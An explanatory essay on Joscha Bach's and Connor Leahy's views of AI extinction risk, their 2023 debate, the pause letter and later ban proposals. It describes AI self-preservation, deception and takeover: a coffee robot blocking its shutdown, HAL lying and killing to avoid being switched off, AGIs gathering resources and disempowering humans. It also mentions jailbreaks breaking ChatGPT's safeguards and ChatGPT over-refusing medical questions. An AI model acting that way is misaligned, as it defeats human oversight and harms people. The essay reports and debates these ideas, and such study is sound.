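# Joscha Bach on AI risk and alignment, and his debate with Connor Leahy

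## Joscha Bach, Connor Leahy and the dispute over AI risk in early 2023

Joscha Bach is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who expects machines to become smarter than people and thinks the world will probably be better for it. Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, a company that tries to make AI systems controllable. He expects such machines to end human civilisation unless people learn to control them first. The two men debated the question in June 2023 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in the episode *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model, three months earlier, and thousands of people had since signed an open letter asking AI laboratories not to train anything stronger for six months.

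Bach came to AI from the study of the mind. He has a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of Osnabrück and wrote the book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, according to Singularity Weblog's *Joscha Bach on AI, Cosmology, Existence and the Bible*. In *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*, Jim Rutt lists posts Bach has held at the Humboldt University of Berlin, the MIT Media Lab, the Harvard Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and Intel Labs. In early 2023 Bach was a research fellow at the Thistledown Foundation, according to the introduction to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*. He later founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC).

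He also built MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture (a computer model of how the parts of a mind work together) that deals with how emotion and motivation steer thinking. In a July 2022 conversation for Intel, Bach explained his view of motivation with the example of a hungry baby. The baby starts life with reflexes for seeking, sucking and swallowing, which together bring milk to the stomach. The stomach returns a pleasure signal, the baby learns to look for milk on purpose, and the reflexes then disappear. Bach considered the mind to be software, a regular pattern in the activity of many cells. He regarded people as one kind of machine and saw no technical reason why other kinds could not be conscious, though he thought none yet was.

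Leahy previously built language models at EleutherAI, a volunteer community he helped found and then led. It developed its models in the open. He left because AI's capabilities were growing much faster than anyone's ability to control them, according to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview by the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. Conjecture keeps its research closed and aims to build systems that stay within known bounds and accept correction.

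### The standard argument for extinction

The dispute has its own vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of what human minds can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want, although Bach also uses the word for agents that choose shared purposes themselves. Leahy set out the usual case for treating AGI as an existential risk in his talk with Greenberg. It has four steps:

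1. Intelligence gives control. Humans go to the moon and chimpanzees do not, and humans run the planet.
2. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves. A brain is small and runs on about 20 watts, and computers have no such limits.
3. Such a machine will pursue some goal or other, and nobody knows how to make sure that it is a goal people share.
4. Energy, resources and knowledge help with almost any goal. The machine will therefore gather them and disempower whoever stands in the way, without any hatred of humans.

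The worry about goals depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, making a machine smarter does nothing to make it kinder. Greenberg raised the natural objection that a very intelligent system would surely know what people meant by their instructions. Leahy replied that knowing was not the difficulty, since ChatGPT could describe its makers' intentions quite well and a cleverly worded prompt could still make it ignore them. He added that OpenAI's staff had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things and that Twitter users had broken the safeguards in two hours. This is good evidence that developers in 2023 could not reliably control a chatbot. It takes a further inference to conclude that a far stronger system would have its own goals and that they would be hostile in effect. Leahy did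 not think the problem hopeless, and guessed that the world's best physicists could work out how neural networks function in about ten years.

Bach accepts that intelligence brings control and that machines will overtake people, but he disagrees with Leahy's claim that the machines' goals will, by default, set them against humanity. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a long interview with Michaël Trazzi from later in 2023, he called the destruction of humanity by a hostile AGI "possible, but it's not super likely".

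Two stories about off switches show the difference. In Leahy's, someone orders a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, then reaches for the off button because the robot is about to run over the cat. The robot blocks the hand because it has calculated that it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, not because it has a will to live. In the Intel conversation, Bach told the story of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He reads HAL as a child a few years old whose upbringing is incomplete. HAL hides a malfunction because he does not trust the crew, lies about it, and kills to stop them from turning him off. More maturity and a shared purpose would have saved the crew, but would help the coffee robot's owner only if they changed what the robot was trying to achieve.

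Bach accepts a conditional form of the argument. In the February 2023 interview excerpted in *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, he said that if people relate to AI only through coercion and exchange, the AI may well conclude that it does not need them, and might then cover their fields with solar cells to power itself. This is almost word for word the last step of Leahy's argument. The remaining dispute is over whether people can have any other kind of relationship with such a machine, and whether they could establish one before it was too late to try again.

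### The open letter and the one-sentence statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and the letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The request was narrower than many critics supposed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that other research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that only a handful of companies were able to train such models.

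*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first wave of signatories a week after the release. Leahy signed too, though he did not agree with everything in the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but complained that it ran together worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the separate worry that humans would lose control over the future. He expected a six-month pause to make almost no difference to the pace of progress, but valued it as practice in coordination. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and argued in *Time* for a much more drastic halt.

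No pause followed. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Max Tegmark, its organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the second text in May 2023. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Karl von Wendt, interviewed in Heil's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, as supporters. Unlike the March letter, the sentence proposed no remedy, so a person could endorse it and still think a pause useless or harmful.

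In August 2023, Bach responded to the spring's calls for a halt on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*), discussing Yudkowsky's article rather than the letter. He was more respectful than many opponents of a pause. He said that too many people dismissed Yudkowsky with counterarguments that Bach also found unconvincing, and he thought large disasters were possible if machines took over processes on which life depends. He then compared Yudkowsky's fear of progress to that of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who believed that industrial society was doomed and had to be undone. Bach said he did not suspect Yudkowsky of violence, but he feared that a frightened reader might turn to it. The comparison represents Yudkowsky's position poorly because Yudkowsky, as Trazzi told Bach in their own interview, wants a delay so that people can build the technology safely, whereas Kaczynski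 wanted to go back. Bach's main complaint to Fridman was that Yudkowsky had tied himself to "a very narrow human aesthetic", and that from the standpoint of life on Earth preventing AI would be "a very big sin".

### Agency, the self and civilisation

That standpoint rests on ideas Bach had held for years. He told Trazzi that "intelligence" is slightly the wrong word and that the real concern is agency, the ability to change the future. His idea of agency comes from control theory. In *Joscha Bach*, an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defined an agent as a controller with a set-point generator, which means that it produces its own target values, or set points. A controller measures how far a quantity is from its target and acts to close the gap. A thermostat does this moment by moment and needs no model of the world. A controller that has to keep the gap small over a long period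 must predict what will happen, like a person who accepts discomfort now for comfort later. Given hard enough targets and enough capacity, the controller ends up modelling itself and its whole surroundings.

Leahy also thought agency was what made AI dangerous. He described AutoGPT, a program released in spring 2023 that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The model generated a plan, and the program carried out the first action, such as a web search, then fed the result back to the model and prompted it for the next step. The example goal that came with the program was to make as much money as possible. Leahy did not think AutoGPT was coherent enough to be dangerous yet, but he told Greenberg that he expected systems of this type to end the world.

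Leahy imagines that a more capable AutoGPT would get better at reaching the target someone typed in. Bach thinks an agent that understands itself can also change the target. He describes human maturity in the same way, saying that adults discover their values are tools for bringing about a world they find beautiful, and that they can revise those values. Here he comes closest to denying the orthogonality thesis, but his own theory makes the denial difficult. He told Intel that "If you don't share purpose, there is no ethics", and that shared purposes must rest on an aesthetic, an idea of what a harmonious world looks like. A machine that is free to choose its targets might choose an aesthetic with no people in it. To rule that out, Bach also has to claim that agents who think clearly enough will arrive at compatible purposes. He makes this claim through his idea of the "longest game", the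 policy an agent would choose if it expected to deal with others indefinitely.

His view of the self explains much of his calm. The self, he said in the same conversation, is "the story that the brain tells itself about a person". The brain maintains this story because it has to connect today's decisions with yesterday's in order to learn from them. In his view, nothing else makes someone the same person from one year to the next, and whoever sees this loses the fear of death. Bach told Trazzi that people are in effect already uploaded, onto a monkey's brain, and might one day move to something better. Trazzi objected that fear is useful when the danger is real, since frightened people work on making systems safe. Bach answered that emotions are a choice and that one should have whichever ones help. A theory of personal identity may change how someone feels about dying, but it has no bearing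 on how likely a machine is to kill everyone, and a person who has accepted their own death may still object to the deaths of others. Bach seems to give this last point some weight. When Fridman offered him an imaginary button that would upload him but end his present identity, he said he would press it, and that his only reservation was his responsibilities to the people close to him.

The third premise is that general intelligence emerges from civilisation. Bach argued this in the June debate, according to the show notes Machine Learning Street Talk published with the recording, and said that biological limits keep any single human from getting very far alone. A person raised without language, books or teachers would not invent physics. A dangerous AI would therefore have to be measured against the whole of human society and its accumulated knowledge, a much stronger opponent than one clever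 individual. But the premise also helps Leahy's case. He had asked Greenberg to picture a thousand copies of a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, each of which had read every book and worked at ten times human speed. Such a group would have a good part of civilisation's knowledge and could probably coordinate better than civilisation does. Bach himself told Fridman that humanity is barely coherent as a species, and likened it to a child.

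### "Longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good"

Around 2022 Trazzi drew a chart that sorted public figures by whether they expected AGI soon and whether they expected it to turn out well. He put Bach close to Yudkowsky. Bach replied that he considered himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". Longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The phrase looks contradictory because "doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

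In The Inside View interview, Bach said he expects people to share the planet with systems that are smarter and more conscious than they are, and that will make many of the decisions humans now make. He thinks those decisions will be better, though anyone who wants humans to stay in charge can call that outcome doom. He argued that since the Second World War the world has changed faster than anyone can forecast, and its elites have stopped making long-range plans. AI could restore foresight, and people who could see the consequences of what they bought or built would find it easier to act together. Bach also considers the alternative to AI bleak, telling Fridman that "if humanity continues, it'll be due to AI".

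The argument about foresight is plausible, but it concerns only competence. Better forecasts improve a decision by the standards of whoever makes it, and Leahy fears that the machines' standards will not be human ones. Bach does not always judge by human standards either. When Fridman asked which AI futures he could be happy with, he said that it depended on his perspective. Most of his life he looks at things as a human being, with human attachments. From a wider perspective, he cares that complex and conscious life continues, and he does not think that life on Earth is about humans. He expects the new minds to coexist with the old ones, but on this wider view "AGI is good" could be true even if no people were left.

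## The June 2023 debate and Bach's later replies to Leahy

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released a live version of the debate in June 2023. The sound was poor, and on 19 June the show published a cleaner recording, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023). A 91-minute podcast edition, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), followed a day later. All three contain the same conversation, and the two men do not seem to have debated in public again. The timed quotations below come from a list that a viewer posted under the recording, so a few words may be wrong.

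### The debate in order

At 5:42 in the debate, Bach said that AGI would very likely arrive within the speakers' lifetimes, perhaps very soon, and called it one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. At 9:10 he said that people with opinions about AI fall into groups, which often form their views through internal dynamics and incentives. He also described, probably without endorsing it, the view that an AI that says racist or sexist things will do great harm to society. Later in 2023 he told Trazzi, in the interview for The Inside View, that placating people who worried about such output made AI worse, and that newspapers were hostile to Silicon Valley because it competed with them for advertising.

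Incentives may explain why some critics hold their views, but they do not make the views false, and people who earn their living by building AI are open to the same suspicion. Leahy's case in the debate did not depend on any group's interests. "I don't want my mom to die," he said at 14:16, and he said the same of himself, the host Tim Scarfe, and Bach. Two minutes later he added that he cared about his friends and family having a good time, not about the unfolding of efficient thermodynamic processes. This was aimed at the wider perspective from which Bach sometimes judges AI. At 20:03 Leahy called AGI the latest step in a chain and said that many of the arguments about it had also applied to nuclear war.

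The conversation then moved to existential risk. At 24:24 Bach compared civilisation to "an irresponsible child", playful and curious but with no sense, as a species, of a duty to survive or to look after life on Earth. Leahy was blunter, saying at 37:45, "By default, humanity ends in ruin." He said this holds for any intelligent species that cannot coordinate, whatever its values. He added that people underestimate how much of intelligence lies outside the brain, in social networks, tools and culture. This is much like Bach's thesis that general intelligence emerges from civilisation, so Leahy accepted one of Bach's main premises but still expected ruin by default.

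The longest chapter, on coherence and alignment, runs from 44:08 to 1:08:32. Leahy pressed Bach on whether people have any control over what happens. If they cannot steer away from the "global minimum", he said at 56:16, then all is lost and Bach should go and spend time with his family until it is over. In optimisation, the phrase means the lowest point on a surface. Leahy used it for the bad outcome that will happen if nobody acts to prevent it. Three minutes later he described two versions of that outcome. In the first, an AGI with more or less random values wins and has no interest in life on Earth. In the second, several such machines coordinate against humanity because they can coordinate and humanity cannot. The second version is a problem for the hope that greater coherence will make machines kinder, since a group of agents can be very coherent among themselves and still treat outsiders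 as an obstacle.

The debate then turned to values. According to MLST's summary, Bach held that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can formally write down "human values" and align an AI with them on everyone's behalf. Leahy thought it would already help to find values that most people endorse, even if they disagree about others. At 1:14:42 they moved on to free will, which Bach defined as an agent's representation that it is making a decision for the first time under uncertainty. He said the question was too deep for the time they had.

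The last chapters were short, and the one on the limits of AI alignment took less than a minute. Leahy accepted that intelligence must have limits but doubted that AI would reach them before humanity was in danger. He worried that even a modestly superhuman system could upset the existing order if its values were wrong. In closing, Bach said he was grateful to have been born at such a fascinating point in history. Leahy said at 1:29:01 that he liked the outcomes Bach liked and that living with a benevolent AGI would be awesome, but he did not think people would get there by default.

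### What they agreed on and what divided them

The two therefore wanted much the same future, and both thought humanity bad at coordinating. Bach conceded still more when Trazzi asked whether AIs that make the right decisions would arrive by default. He said no, and that the first systems would be stupid. He compared them to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. He said people might have difficulty stopping a golem with the wrong script, and Leahy's coffee robot is an example of one.

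They still disagreed about whether people can steer the development of AI. Bach called global control of AI unrealistic and said regulation might address some concerns but could not stop progress. He told Trazzi that the leading powers had to build nuclear weapons once these became possible, and that AGI creates the same incentive because whoever lacks it risks living under somebody else's control. Leahy believed that people have more influence over the future than the default outcome suggests, and that with enough time and effort they could develop both the technology and the coordination needed for a good AGI.

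Leahy's remark about going home to one's family is a reason to try steering, but not evidence that steering is possible. If it is impossible, trying loses little that was not already lost, and if it is possible, trying may save everyone. Bach's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion, because a species that coordinates badly may still do so occasionally when the stakes are high enough. His own good outcome depends on some coordination. If golems are dangerous and are what developers build by default, his outcome requires that nobody release a sufficiently powerful golem first. A few careful laboratories cannot ensure that alone, however good their research is.

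The men also disagreed about what gives values their authority. Leahy thought it was enough that he and nearly everyone else want certain people to stay alive. Bach thought a desire justifies nothing until someone has examined it. Bach's point about formal specification is strong against any plan to write out all of human morality and install it in a machine, but Leahy's plan was more modest. Two people who disagree about religion, meat and taxes can agree that they do not want a machine to kill their families, and an AI that respected this shared wish would remove most of what Leahy fears. Getting a machine to respect it is the hard part, and human disagreement contributes little to that difficulty.

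### "You die, Joscha"

Trazzi thought the debate had been too short, so he took it further in his own interview, which ran more than three hours. There he read out a passage from Leahy that he thought Bach had never really answered. Leahy had granted that it would be good if everyone had a pocket AGI that was fully aligned with human values and built into their own thinking. But he said someone has to work out how to make one, and "If you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die."

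Bach first answered that he expected to die within about thirty years anyway, and that Trazzi would die too, perhaps a little later. At present death is certain for everybody, he said, whereas with AGI "you may or may not die". He added that somebody does have to do the work, though it need not be Trazzi. He argued that plenty of people were already panicking about AI or had lost hope, and one more would only strengthen their camp. Too few, in his view, were studying how to make AI capable of sharing purposes with humans, which he considered the most important AI safety research in the world. He wanted this research to start small, perhaps with an AI on the level of a cat, and to follow safety protocols like those in biotechnology.

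The first part has some merit if one thinks only of oneself. To use invented figures, suppose that a person has 30 years left, and that AGI will either kill them at once, with probability *p*, or extend their remaining life to 300 years. Their expected remaining life with AGI is 300 × (1 − *p*) years, which is more than 30 for any *p* below 90%. Somebody who cared only about the length of their own life could therefore rationally accept a very high risk of death.

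When one person dies, their children, friends and unfinished work carry on, which is a large part of what makes death bearable. Extinction ends all of that at once. It also takes the lives of people who are now five years old and of everyone who would have been born later, and none of them agreed to the bet. Leahy's list in the debate included his mother and Bach as well as himself, so a reply about Bach's own mortality could not answer it.

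Bach has his own reasons to see this. Elsewhere in the same interview, he told Trazzi that pleasure is only a means to project agency into the future, for instance by creating new generations. He called a life of taking things for oneself and leaving no children pointless, like that of a tapeworm without offspring. By that standard, extinction would be the worst thing that could happen unless something else inherited the future, which Bach thinks is possible. Trazzi brought up a tweet in which Bach said he did not want to die but wanted even more for "our mind children", meaning AIs, to live. When asked whether he put them ahead of his actual children, Bach said he cared about all his children.

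Bach's calm about death therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that minds of another kind can count as heirs, a value judgement that Leahy plainly does not share. The second is that the minds people actually build will count as heirs, a prediction that Bach's own remarks about golems cast doubt on.

Bach argued similarly about the species. When Trazzi asked for his probability of doom, Bach said that in the physical universe it is one on a long enough timescale. When Trazzi narrowed the question to the next hundred years, Bach was not sure that this made a difference, since even in the best case humans will gradually evolve into something too alien for people today to care about. But the timescale matters greatly to anyone alive now. Trazzi had already pointed out that the chance of an asteroid or a nuclear war adds up over millions of years, and that a claim about the next one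 or two centuries is much bigger and needs much stronger support.

The second part of Bach's reply is better, and it brings him closer to Leahy than he seems to have noticed. Leahy said that people will die unless someone does the necessary research. Bach agreed that someone must, named the research, and said that it "is currently not happening". He also told Trazzi that AGI could arrive any day or take 80 years, and that he leaned towards the next few years. Together, these statements describe an emergency. Bach argues for responding to it by doing the research faster, but not by asking everyone else to slow down.

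### Where an "ought" comes from

Bach's other reply concerned David Hume's eighteenth-century point that statements about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be the case without some further premise. Bach accepted this. People commit murder, for example, but it does not follow that murder is good. He thought Leahy had drawn the wrong lesson from Hume's rule. On his reading, Leahy concluded that since facts cannot justify a morality, there are only preferences. Leahy prefers that his mother does not suffer, other people prefer other things, and only conflict and negotiation remain. Bach objected that nobody can simply posit a preference, and that liking chocolate is not a reason to steal it.

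This objection is fair. "I do not want my mother to die" is a statement of fact about Leahy, and no duty for anyone else follows from it. But Leahy doesn't need such a duty, because he is telling people who already want their families to live what they must do to achieve that. His argument fails only against listeners who don't care whether their families live, and he would find few of those.

Bach proposed that every "ought" has to come from an "is", meaning that people must look at the conditions of their existence, what is possible, and what their choices will lead to. He connected this with the idea that agents act to minimise free energy, which in neuroscience is roughly a measure of how badly an organism's model of the world fits what it senses. In Bach's looser description, an agent observes its circumstances and makes the most of them "for the type of agent that you are", so that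 it can control more of the future. He said Leahy was wrong to treat preferences as fixed. His example was a parent who hates the dentist but still has to take the children there, and so must learn to want to.

Preferences do change, and Bach is right that a grown-up can work on them, but the dentist example does not derive a value from a fact. The parent gives up a weak wish, to avoid the dentist, for a stronger one, that the children be healthy. The parent can learn from facts about teeth how to serve the stronger wish, but the wish does not come from those facts. Trazzi saw the gap and asked whether Bach was deriving morality from the drive to perpetuate one's genes or identity. Bach said that this was only one source, and that in the end it was a matter of thinking about consequences for the future. But people who have worked out the consequences still need a standard for judging which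 possible future is better.

Bach's most vivid example comes from the film *Conan the Barbarian*, in which Conan says that the best thing in life is to crush your enemies and hear the lamentations of their women. Bach said that this answer has full integrity for a barbarian warrior. Genghis Khan lived by something like it and was enormously successful, with descendants still in power in many places. Bach objected to such values because they no longer work. Barbarian warriors have poor opportunities these days, and nobody who adopts their values can play a very long game. This objection makes conquest wrong only as long as it doesn't work. A machine strong enough to do without people could reason the same way and conclude that conquest works very well in its circumstances. Bach's theory of the longest game is his attempt to block that conclusion.

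Trazzi defended Leahy throughout this exchange. He said that any moral theory will include some basics that nearly everyone accepts, such as not wanting pain. Bach replied that some people enjoy pain, and asked whether a life without any would still be meaningful. Trazzi answered that they enjoy it only in certain contexts. He then offered Bach a trade in which Trazzi would kill Bach's dog, erase the whole family's memory of it and leave ten dollars in Bach's pocket. Although the family would never feel the loss, Bach refused at once, without working anything out from the conditions of his existence. His refusal looks very much like the kind of plain preference Leahy had relied on.

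Trazzi's last point was that Bach seemed to have ended up with values close to Leahy's. Asked how he played the long game from day to day, Bach had said that he tried to survive until his children had left home and to be good to the people close to him. He agreed with Trazzi but added that he was also a vegetarian for ethical reasons, a choice he made at fourteen. He admitted that he had no rational argument that others should put the suffering of animals above their own nutrition. He also said that most people don't choose their values, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the debate that individuals determine their own. The exchange suggests that two people can agree on what to protect long before they agree on why, and that this may be enough to decide whether to build a dangerous machine, though it doesn't prove that Leahy's preferences have any special authority.

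### Reception

Little was written about the debate, and no well-known alignment researcher seems to have published an assessment of it. Trazzi's interview is the most substantial response. The comments under the recording are mostly about the speakers' manner. One viewer praised Bach's empathy and respect, while another found Leahy "annoying and standoffish" and thought he had brushed aside questions that deserved an hour of discussion. A third gave a better summary than most, remarking that the two seemed to agree on quite a lot.

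Leahy's later debate with Beff Jezos attracted more attention. Jezos founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The debate received a long write-up on the forum LessWrong, *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*. Leahy's style came up there too, when a commenter doubted that his "current persona" would do AI safety much good. Such complaints may matter for a campaigner, but they don't affect who was right.

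### Leahy's campaign to ban superintelligence

In 2023 Leahy still spoke of good AGI as something people could work out with enough time. His later work has aimed to get that time by law. In late 2024 he discussed *The Compendium*, a long document on extinction risk, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He also talked about how developers grow modern AI systems instead of writing them, and about the need for a science of intelligence. While still chief executive of Conjecture, he appeared on *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, from ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti directs.

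By July 2026 Leahy was running ControlAI's work in the United States. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group asks for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, or systems far more capable than people. In the Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he argued that a ban may be the safest course because nobody yet understands such systems. A ban goes far beyond the six-month pause he had backed in March 2023, and Bach had told him that this kind of control was unrealistic.

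Politicians have since taken up the idea. By early September 2026, bills in both the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

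The American bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). Leahy had made the nuclear comparison twenty minutes into the debate. Legislators now propose such bans, which is some evidence against Bach's view that control is unrealistic, since even a six-month pause had failed to gain traction by June 2023. But a ban is much easier to propose than to pass, and a US law would not by itself stop a laboratory in another country.

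## Bach's case against delaying AI, 2023 to 2026

Bach opposes even measures much milder than a ban. In the 2023 interview for The Inside View, Trazzi asked only for some slowdown, to give researchers more time to make the technology safe. Bach replied, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" He said that what is delayed just happens later or not at all. He gave several arguments for this, and Trazzi objected to most of them.

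### Locusts

Bach thinks humanity is already in danger. For ages a few hundred million people lived by farming, and then technology quickly raised the number to several billion. He compares this to locusts, which, as he understands them, are normally harmless grasshoppers that can switch to eating and breeding as fast as possible. Once enough switch, the rest must follow or go hungry, and together they strip the land for years. In the same way, a country that chose to live sustainably would lose out to those that did not. "Per default, we are dead," he said. He meant mainly that a peaceful technological civilisation with plenty of food would end, not necessarily that every human would die.

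Bach granted that living conditions are better than in the past and still improving, but doubted that the trend would last. His main example was climate change. He could imagine remedies, such as putting dust into the atmosphere to cool the planet, but was not sure that countries could coordinate on one. Trazzi thought such evidence should move anyone's estimate by only a few percentage points, and that AI was the larger danger. He asked how likely it was that half of the people now alive would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach said, because too many factors interact and forecasts that far ahead are usually terrible. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give a number, but also a reason to doubt that civilisation will collapse by default.

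Bach hopes AI will help by showing people the consequences of what they buy and decide. But he says his locusts are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A locust would therefore have to eat even if it foresaw the famine perfectly. Later in the interview he gives an example of the usual remedy, in which drivers pay taxes for police to enforce a speed limit on them so that everybody gets home sooner. An enforced limit on the AI race would be the same type of remedy.

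### Who builds it

Bach doesn't believe that anyone could enforce limits on AI development. In 2023 he suspected that existing language models might already be enough for AGI if someone combined a hundred copies of one, each working like an area of the brain. To rule that out, governments would have to roll back existing technology and perhaps outlaw powerful graphics chips. If researchers gave up large language models, they might turn to methods that need less data and hardware, and those could be even more dangerous. He also thinks AI is so useful that people in Russia, Iran or their own basements would keep developing it anyway.

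Bach told Trazzi, "What you can change is who is going to build it." People can also influence how they build it and whether the new mind arrives in the middle of a fight. Bach compared himself to one of Tolkien's hobbits, who cannot turn the dark lord Sauron into a hobbit by setting a good example and can only be the best hobbit possible.

Trazzi agreed that nobody could stop AI completely, but thought a partial slowdown could still help. He guessed that the leading laboratories were two or three years ahead of China and the open-source developers, and wanted them to use that lead to work on safety. Even if AGI is inevitable, people can still affect when it arrives, and the date matters if safety research takes time. Bach could have replied that a lead of a few years is easy to lose, and that a slowdown by the careful laboratories alone would use it up. But that would be a reason to slow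 everyone down, and whether this is possible is a political question.

### Cars, cookie banners and green teams

Bach also distrusts the people who would run such a slowdown. He expects regulation to block useful AI and leave dangerous AI alone. Cars are dangerous, he said, but slower research would have delayed them and made them worse without making them safer. Laws against internet crime came after the crimes, and he thinks they work fairly well. If every new platform had needed approval from an agency like the FDA, which licenses medicines in the United States, few companies could have afforded to start one.

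Bach used Europe's data protection law as an example of what to expect from AI regulation. In his view, its most visible result is the cookie banner, which people click away dozens of times a day and which doesn't stop hackers. He feared a similar result from a proposed European rule against AI that models emotions, since such software could be useful in psychology. He would rather regulate particular uses once people understand them.

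Trazzi asked whether this meant waiting for bad things to happen and then voting on which ones not to repeat. Bach answered with the benefits of self-driving cars. Trazzi then asked what chance of survival would be high enough to switch on an AGI, 90% or 99%, and Bach said only that AI was pretty much certain to happen. He had already admitted that AI might be the first technology to turn out badly on the whole, though he would find that surprising. In that case his method could fail, because engineers and legislators can make changes after a car crash, but people can learn from an AI accident only if enough of them survive it.

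When Trazzi asked what AI law he would pass as president of the United States, Bach said that every change to any law should come with a measurable target and a deadline, perhaps six months or five years away. If the law missed its target, it would lapse automatically. If nobody could say how to measure its benefits, it might be too early to pass it.

Bach's standard is sensible for most laws, but it is hard to apply to a law against extinction, because people would still be alive whether the law had worked or had been unnecessary. Legislators would have to measure a proxy, such as how often new models violate instructions in tests. A short pause with a fixed end date would already meet half of the standard, because it would lapse unless someone renewed it.

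Bach's argument about the harm of preventing a technology is stronger. Many companies have a red team that looks for ways a product could do harm. Bach wants them to add a green team to study what people lose when a technology is prevented. He said a red team for the early internet would have foreseen pornography and much else, and there might be no internet today. He also described a man whose vets could not work out what was wrong with his dog. ChatGPT suggested a diagnosis, a vet found it plausible, and the dog lived. Bach complained that by the time of the interview, ChatGPT refused such questions because it could not give medical advice.

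Trazzi had started this exchange by estimating that 0.1% to 1% of the money going into AI was spent on safety, and asking what the share should be. Bach asked in return how much of a film's budget should go to making sure nobody imitates its violence. Trazzi thought companies make their chatbots refuse requests mainly to protect their own reputations, but he raised a more serious case, an AI that helps someone design a virus. Bach answered that published papers already contained better information than the models did, and that the laboratory work was the hard part. But he accepted that open publication is a bad idea for pathogens, and he had no opinion yet on open-source AI as capable as a person.

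The dog is a real loss, and a safety team that never counts such losses will prevent too much. But most of what a delay withholds will arrive later. If a cure comes in 2045 instead of 2030, it will be too late for many people. That is a serious loss, but it ends when the cure arrives, while extinction is permanent. Bach's comparison therefore depends on whether a delay could become permanent.

### Photosynthesis

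Trazzi asked Bach whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs could live. Bach did not answer directly. He asked Trazzi to imagine being a microbe on the early Earth, when life was mostly thin films and clusters around undersea vents, and noticing that other microbes were experimenting with photosynthesis. The microbe might want to delay this for a few billion years, because photosynthesis would displace many of its kind. But without photosynthesis there would have been no animals or people. Bach thinks AGI could take life to another level in the same way.

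Trazzi said that the analogy almost persuaded him. He then imagined offering the microbe a button with a 10% chance of bringing about photosynthesis and a 90% chance of killing everyone, and said he didn't think the microbe would press it. Bach then talked about the intelligent forests in *The Lord of the Rings* and did not give his own odds.

The analogy is also misleading because everyone who hears it is descended from organisms that benefited from photosynthesis. If photosynthesis had sterilised the planet, nobody would be around to draw the opposite lesson. Trazzi had also mentioned a wait of 30 or 40 years, not billions. If a good future with AGI would last a million years, postponing it by 20 years loses 0.002% of it, and a tiny improvement in the odds of getting that future would make up for the loss. The case for taking care at the start is stronger if the future is as long and rich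 as Bach has in mind.

Bach answered that the present is not good enough to preserve. Evolution adapts living things through suffering and death, and he doubts that people can replace it with deliberate design without AGI. He asked whether a tribal chieftain would have been right to prevent technological society, which damages nature but saves people from starving in a drought. He said he had no easy answer, but he would not trust people who want to "lock in the status quo". Trazzi replied that he didn't want to lock in anything and was trying to improve the odds of the future Bach hoped for.

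### What a delay would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows what the two men would need to settle. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that AI built now has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that every year without it carries a 0.2% chance of some other catastrophe. Suppose also, in Bach's favour, that successful AI removes those other dangers, and that a catastrophe of either kind is final. Call AI's present failure probability *p*, the yearly risk from other causes *r*, the length of the delay in years *T*, and AI's failure probability after the delay *q*. Waiting gives the better chance of survival if

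(1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

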